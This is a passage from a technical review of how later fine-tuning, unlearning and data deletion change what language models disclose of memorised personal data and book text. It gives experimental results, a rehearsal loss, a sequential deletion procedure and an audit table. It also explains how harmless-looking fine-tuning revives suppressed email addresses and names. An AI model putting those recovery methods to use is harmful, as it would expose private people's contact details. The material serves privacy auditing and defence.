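Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If none is right and none is blank, all the scores are equal and the question has no effect. Training therefore mainly strengthens answers that the model could already sometimes produce.

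| Model | Addresses given, of 200 (before / after) | Real addresses listed in free recall (before / after) | Refusal rate (before / after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 / 10 | 0 / 16 | 86.3% / 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 / 27 | 5 / 65 | 12.9% / 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 / 74 | 50 / 83 | 8.8% / 8.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1's recall rose from 15.5% to 37% after the training. Guessing is unlikely to explain the increase, because the models still produced none of the 100 decoy addresses, and the researchers had already discarded real addresses that followed an obvious pattern. In free recall, 82.0% of the addresses DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were genuine before the training and 82.2% afterwards. If the training had only made the model more likely to invent addresses, that share would have dropped.

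The fall in refusals explains little of the rise in correct answers. Qwen3-8B went from answering about 14% of the requests to 19%. If the extra answers had been right as often as the earlier ones, its number of correct answers would have risen from 1 to fewer than 2, not to 10.

A developer who checked only refusal rates and general ability before approving this update would have missed the change. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often as before while giving more than twice as many addresses. Qwen3-8B's score on 60 general-knowledge questions moved between 78% and 89% during training, with no downward trend. Neither check measures how likely the model is to give the right address when it answers. For example, if that likelihood rose from 2% to 5% per draw, the chance of disclosure in the ten draws used for each prompt would more than double.

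The results come from the version of each model that leaked most during training. This inflates them somewhat, but hardly enough to explain 43 extra addresses. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the training questions as free of personal data, but the example they print asks for a named person's birthday. Some of the questions may therefore have resembled the test, where the model also had to supply a detail about a named person.

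All three were ordinary instruction-tuned models that had not undergone privacy DPO or unlearning, so the claim that the same training would undo either defence is only an inference.

### The same effect with copyrighted books

A study of novels found a similar effect on a larger scale. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into passages from Haruki Murakami's books. They then gave the models summaries of books by other authors and measured the share of each book's words that the outputs reproduced in runs of at least five words. The average share was 7% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning and 49% across the three models afterwards. About three quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, but the longest exact passage had more than 460 words.

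Llama 3.1 405B can be compared across stages because its developer released it both before and after instruction tuning. The base model reproduced up to 92% of a book by this measure. After instruction tuning, the model reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, and after fine-tuning on Murakami, between 49.7% and 80.3%. Instruction tuning had mostly suppressed the text, much as refusal training suppresses an identifier.

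Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, brought back about as much memorised text as training on Murakami's, while training on machine-written stories brought back little. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, because the models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels then but not the machine-written stories. The factual questions in the Enron study also drew on material that the models had probably seen in pretraining. Further training that makes a model recall its pretraining data may therefore be the riskiest kind. However, text from popular books came back much more readily than text from obscure ones, so a phone number that appeared on only a handful of pages may be harder to revive than passages from a bestseller.

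### Harmless fine-tuning of treated models

Several 2026 studies tested models after unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used unlearning to try to make a Llama 2 model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on one of two harmless datasets and asked it for the ten authors' full names. One dataset contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions asking for different authors' names, in the same format as the test.

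| Fine-tuning steps | Names recovered, same authors | Names recovered, same question format |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The format of the questions thus mattered more than their subject. Models treated with DPO or trained to answer "I don't know" recovered almost all the names within a few steps, while those treated with gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer. In a separate test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the books did.

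According to Yoon and colleagues, this happens because unlearning lowered the probability of the answers' opening words more than the probability of the names. The forgotten answers all began in nearly the same way ("The full name of the author is..."), and when the researchers supplied that opening, a treated model gave the right name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on questions of the same form restores the opening, and the model then gives the name. A company that treats a model to withhold phone numbers and later trains it to answer questions about its own departments' numbers could accidentally make the withheld numbers recoverable again.

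Their remedy is to reword each question in the forget set before unlearning, so that the records no longer share one form. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded set, the same-format fine-tuning recovered no names. The rewording also roughly doubled the model's score on authors it was supposed to remember, from 0.16 to 0.31, because the model needed fewer steps to forget the others. With only ten names, these percentages are rough, but rewording takes little effort and has little downside for a developer.

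NPO appeared more robust in *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models on data they had generated themselves. The researchers had GPT-2 Medium memorise Enron addresses, then trained it on Wikipedia text until it gave only 42 of 100 test addresses. Fine-tuning an adapter on 50 of the model's own guesses raised the count to 63. With the same adapter, a model that had never seen the 100 addresses gave only 13, so the gain depended on earlier memorisation. In two versions treated with NPO instead of the Wikipedia training, the count rose from 71 to 71.3 in one and stayed at 32 in the other.

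The NPO result is less reassuring than it looks. Both versions still disclosed many addresses before the fine-tuning. The stronger one disclosed exactly 32 addresses in every run, even when the researchers chose the training guesses at random, which suggests that the fine-tuning hardly changed its answers. In the Enron experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on 50 real records did bring back most of the data after NPO.

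The self-generated data also failed to restore addresses made of random characters, and their recall stayed at 1%. Phone and insurance numbers are more like random strings than like Enron addresses, so this method may be less likely to recover them.

A model that resists relearning may simply have become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, therefore measure both. Their method rehearses a later update before release. It fine-tunes a copy of the treated model on the forgotten answers, records the change in weights $\Delta$, and minimises

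$$\mathcal{L}_F(\theta + \Delta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\theta_0 + \Delta} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta + \Delta}\right)\right]$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model after ordinary unlearning, $\theta$ the version in training, $\mathcal{L}_F$ the unlearning loss and $\lambda$ a weight. The first term keeps the records suppressed even after the update. The second keeps the model close to a reference that has had the same update, so the training doesn't penalise whatever useful things the update taught. On average, the method reduced relearning from harmless data by 9.9 percentage points and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5. With a reference that had not had the update, relearning stayed low but the model learned new tasks worse than before.

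### Adding or deleting records can expose other people

Changes to the training data can also move risk from one person to another. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, once each, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and counted the training-data addresses in its output.

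To study additions, researchers trained ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses and each later one adding another 10% to the previous model's set. With sampling, the model trained on half of the addresses produced 57 addresses, and the one trained on all of them produced 283. Adding addresses also made those already in the data easier to extract. The first 10% came out up to 7.5 times as often once the other 90% were added. In 41 of 45 comparisons, a given set of addresses leaked more from the model trained on more addresses.

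Memorisation can also surface late in a single training run. The model did not produce some addresses soon after seeing them but did produce them at a later checkpoint, usually because the text in between contained similar names. When Borkar and colleagues removed the overlapping text and repeated that stretch of training, 167 of 177 such addresses no longer appeared. An audit that covers only the newest data would miss these late-appearing addresses.

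To test deletions, the researchers used exact removal, in which they took out every address the model had produced, fine-tuned the original base model again without those addresses, and repeated the test. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that had not appeared before. It took four rounds before the same snippets, with greedy decoding, produced no new addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Because training involves chance, the researchers also trained five models on the full data for comparison. In every trial, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these five did.

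The newly exposed addresses were already close to extraction, since the first model could predict them unusually easily. An invented example shows one way a deletion could expose them. Suppose that, after some snippet, a model gives Marta Ilves's email address a probability of 0.40 and a colleague's 0.35. Greedy decoding always produces Marta's. The developer then deletes her address and retrains, and the freed probability spreads over the other continuations in proportion to their existing probabilities. The colleague's address now has a probability of 0.58, and greedy decoding produces it every time. With sampling, the change is smaller, from 35% to 58%, so greedy decoding probably exaggerates the effect, but the colleague's address becomes easier to extract with either method.

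Marta's record has been removed in the strict sense, but this does not guarantee that other people's data is safe. Approximate unlearning, which Borkar and colleagues did not test, can have the same side effect. The Enron experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues showed this for one address outside the treated set.

### Deletion requests that arrive one after another

Most experiments run unlearning on a model only once, while a real service receives deletion requests for as long as it runs. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, applied gradient ascent to Llama 3 8B for 100 deletion requests in sequence. After about 25, accuracy had dropped sharply on the retained data as well as the forgotten data. Jang and colleagues had found that four successive batches did almost no harm, so results from a short series of deletions cannot be assumed to hold for a long one.

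Much of the ability a model loses over repeated deletions is due to similarity between the requests. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that earlier rounds of unlearning suppressed related text, so the model had already partly forgotten each new set of records before it was processed. Applying full-strength unlearning anyway went too far and reduced the model's ability more than unlearning each set separately. Contact lines are extremely similar to one another, so this probably affects them too.

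One avoidable cause may be using the latest treated model as the reference in each round of NPO. Under NPO's formula, the weight $W$ then starts at 1 again, even for a record that earlier rounds have already made much less likely. Keeping the original model as the reference makes the push on that record weaker from the start.

Xu and colleagues leave text out of the forget set if it closely resembles earlier deletion requests. This is risky for personal data, since two contact lines can be almost identical apart from the number. They therefore add a second check, which keeps a passage in the set if leaving it out noticeably changes the loss. They also choose a harsher or milder unlearning method for each request and update only the layers most relevant to it. They tested this on up to 300 requests.

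Protecting the retained data can weaken the forgetting. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested four successive unlearning requests on news articles and found that SimNPO, a variant of NPO, lost 37% of the retained knowledge between the first request and the fourth. Adding a term that separates forgotten from retained text inside the model reduced that figure to 3%, but the forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.60. Later deletions can also bring back content that was deleted earlier. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) reports that gradient ascent with a KL term tended to relearn content from previous rounds, and that DPO failed to unlearn effectively in the first place.

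*ICCU* (2026) sets out what a sequential method should achieve: the result should not depend on the order of the requests, and a new request should neither undo earlier ones nor wear down the model's general ability. The simplest way to get close to this is to start every round from the same untreated model:

1. Log each request, and check whether the model reproduces the identifier. For a hosted model, block it with an output filter until the next round.
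2. Collect requests into rounds short enough to satisfy the duty to erase without undue delay.
3. If the data entered during fine-tuning, delete the records and train the adapter again.
4. Otherwise, return to the untreated model and treat the full list of old and new requests, in small mixed chunks with similar retained records.
5. Test this round's records, all earlier rounds' records and a sample of everyone else's before release.

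The fourth step takes more work as the list grows, and the developer must tightly control the untreated model and the deleted records. A developer who can't do that has to continue from the latest treated model, and should measure each new record before treating it, then treat it only as much as is still necessary.

### When to retest, and on whose records

| Event | Records to retest | Main warning sign |
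|---|---|---|
| Any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, even without personal data | Everyone treated so far, and a sample of people never treated | More correct identifiers under repeated sampling |
| Training on new personal data | Older records that share names or email domains with the new ones | Identifiers that were not extractable before |
| Retraining after a deletion | People still in the data, starting with those closest to extraction | Another person's identifier in place of the deleted one |
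| A further round of unlearning | This round's people, all earlier rounds' and people with similar records | Earlier records returning, or true values becoming conspicuously unlikely |
| Quantising, merging or distilling the model | The same as after fine-tuning | Any change from the version that passed |

Each retest should use the same prompts and sampling settings as the baseline audit, and include decoys. The log-likelihood of every identifier is the most useful early warning, because it can show that a record is becoming easier to extract before the model produces it. Any control model should go through the same update, as in the relearning test.

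In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, recovery rose and fell during fine-tuning, so a single test at the end could miss the peak. A developer choosing between several checkpoints should test each one. If the developer is fine-tuning the model to simulate what other people might do to it, they should report the result from the checkpoint with the highest recovery.

To retest a model for deleted records, a developer must keep some information about what those records contained. A developer who doesn't want to keep the identifiers can store a keyed hash of each one, a scrambled code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Software can then hash any identifier in the model's output and look for a match. This doesn't work for measuring log-likelihoods, which requires the identifier itself, and the list of hashes still needs protection.

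If an update fails, the developer can go back to the previous version or repeat the privacy treatment after the update. The treatment is best done as the last training stage anyway. A developer who releases open weights cannot control later training, so they have to rehearse it before release by fine-tuning a copy on harmless data, including questions in the same format as the forget set, and auditing the result as if it were the product.
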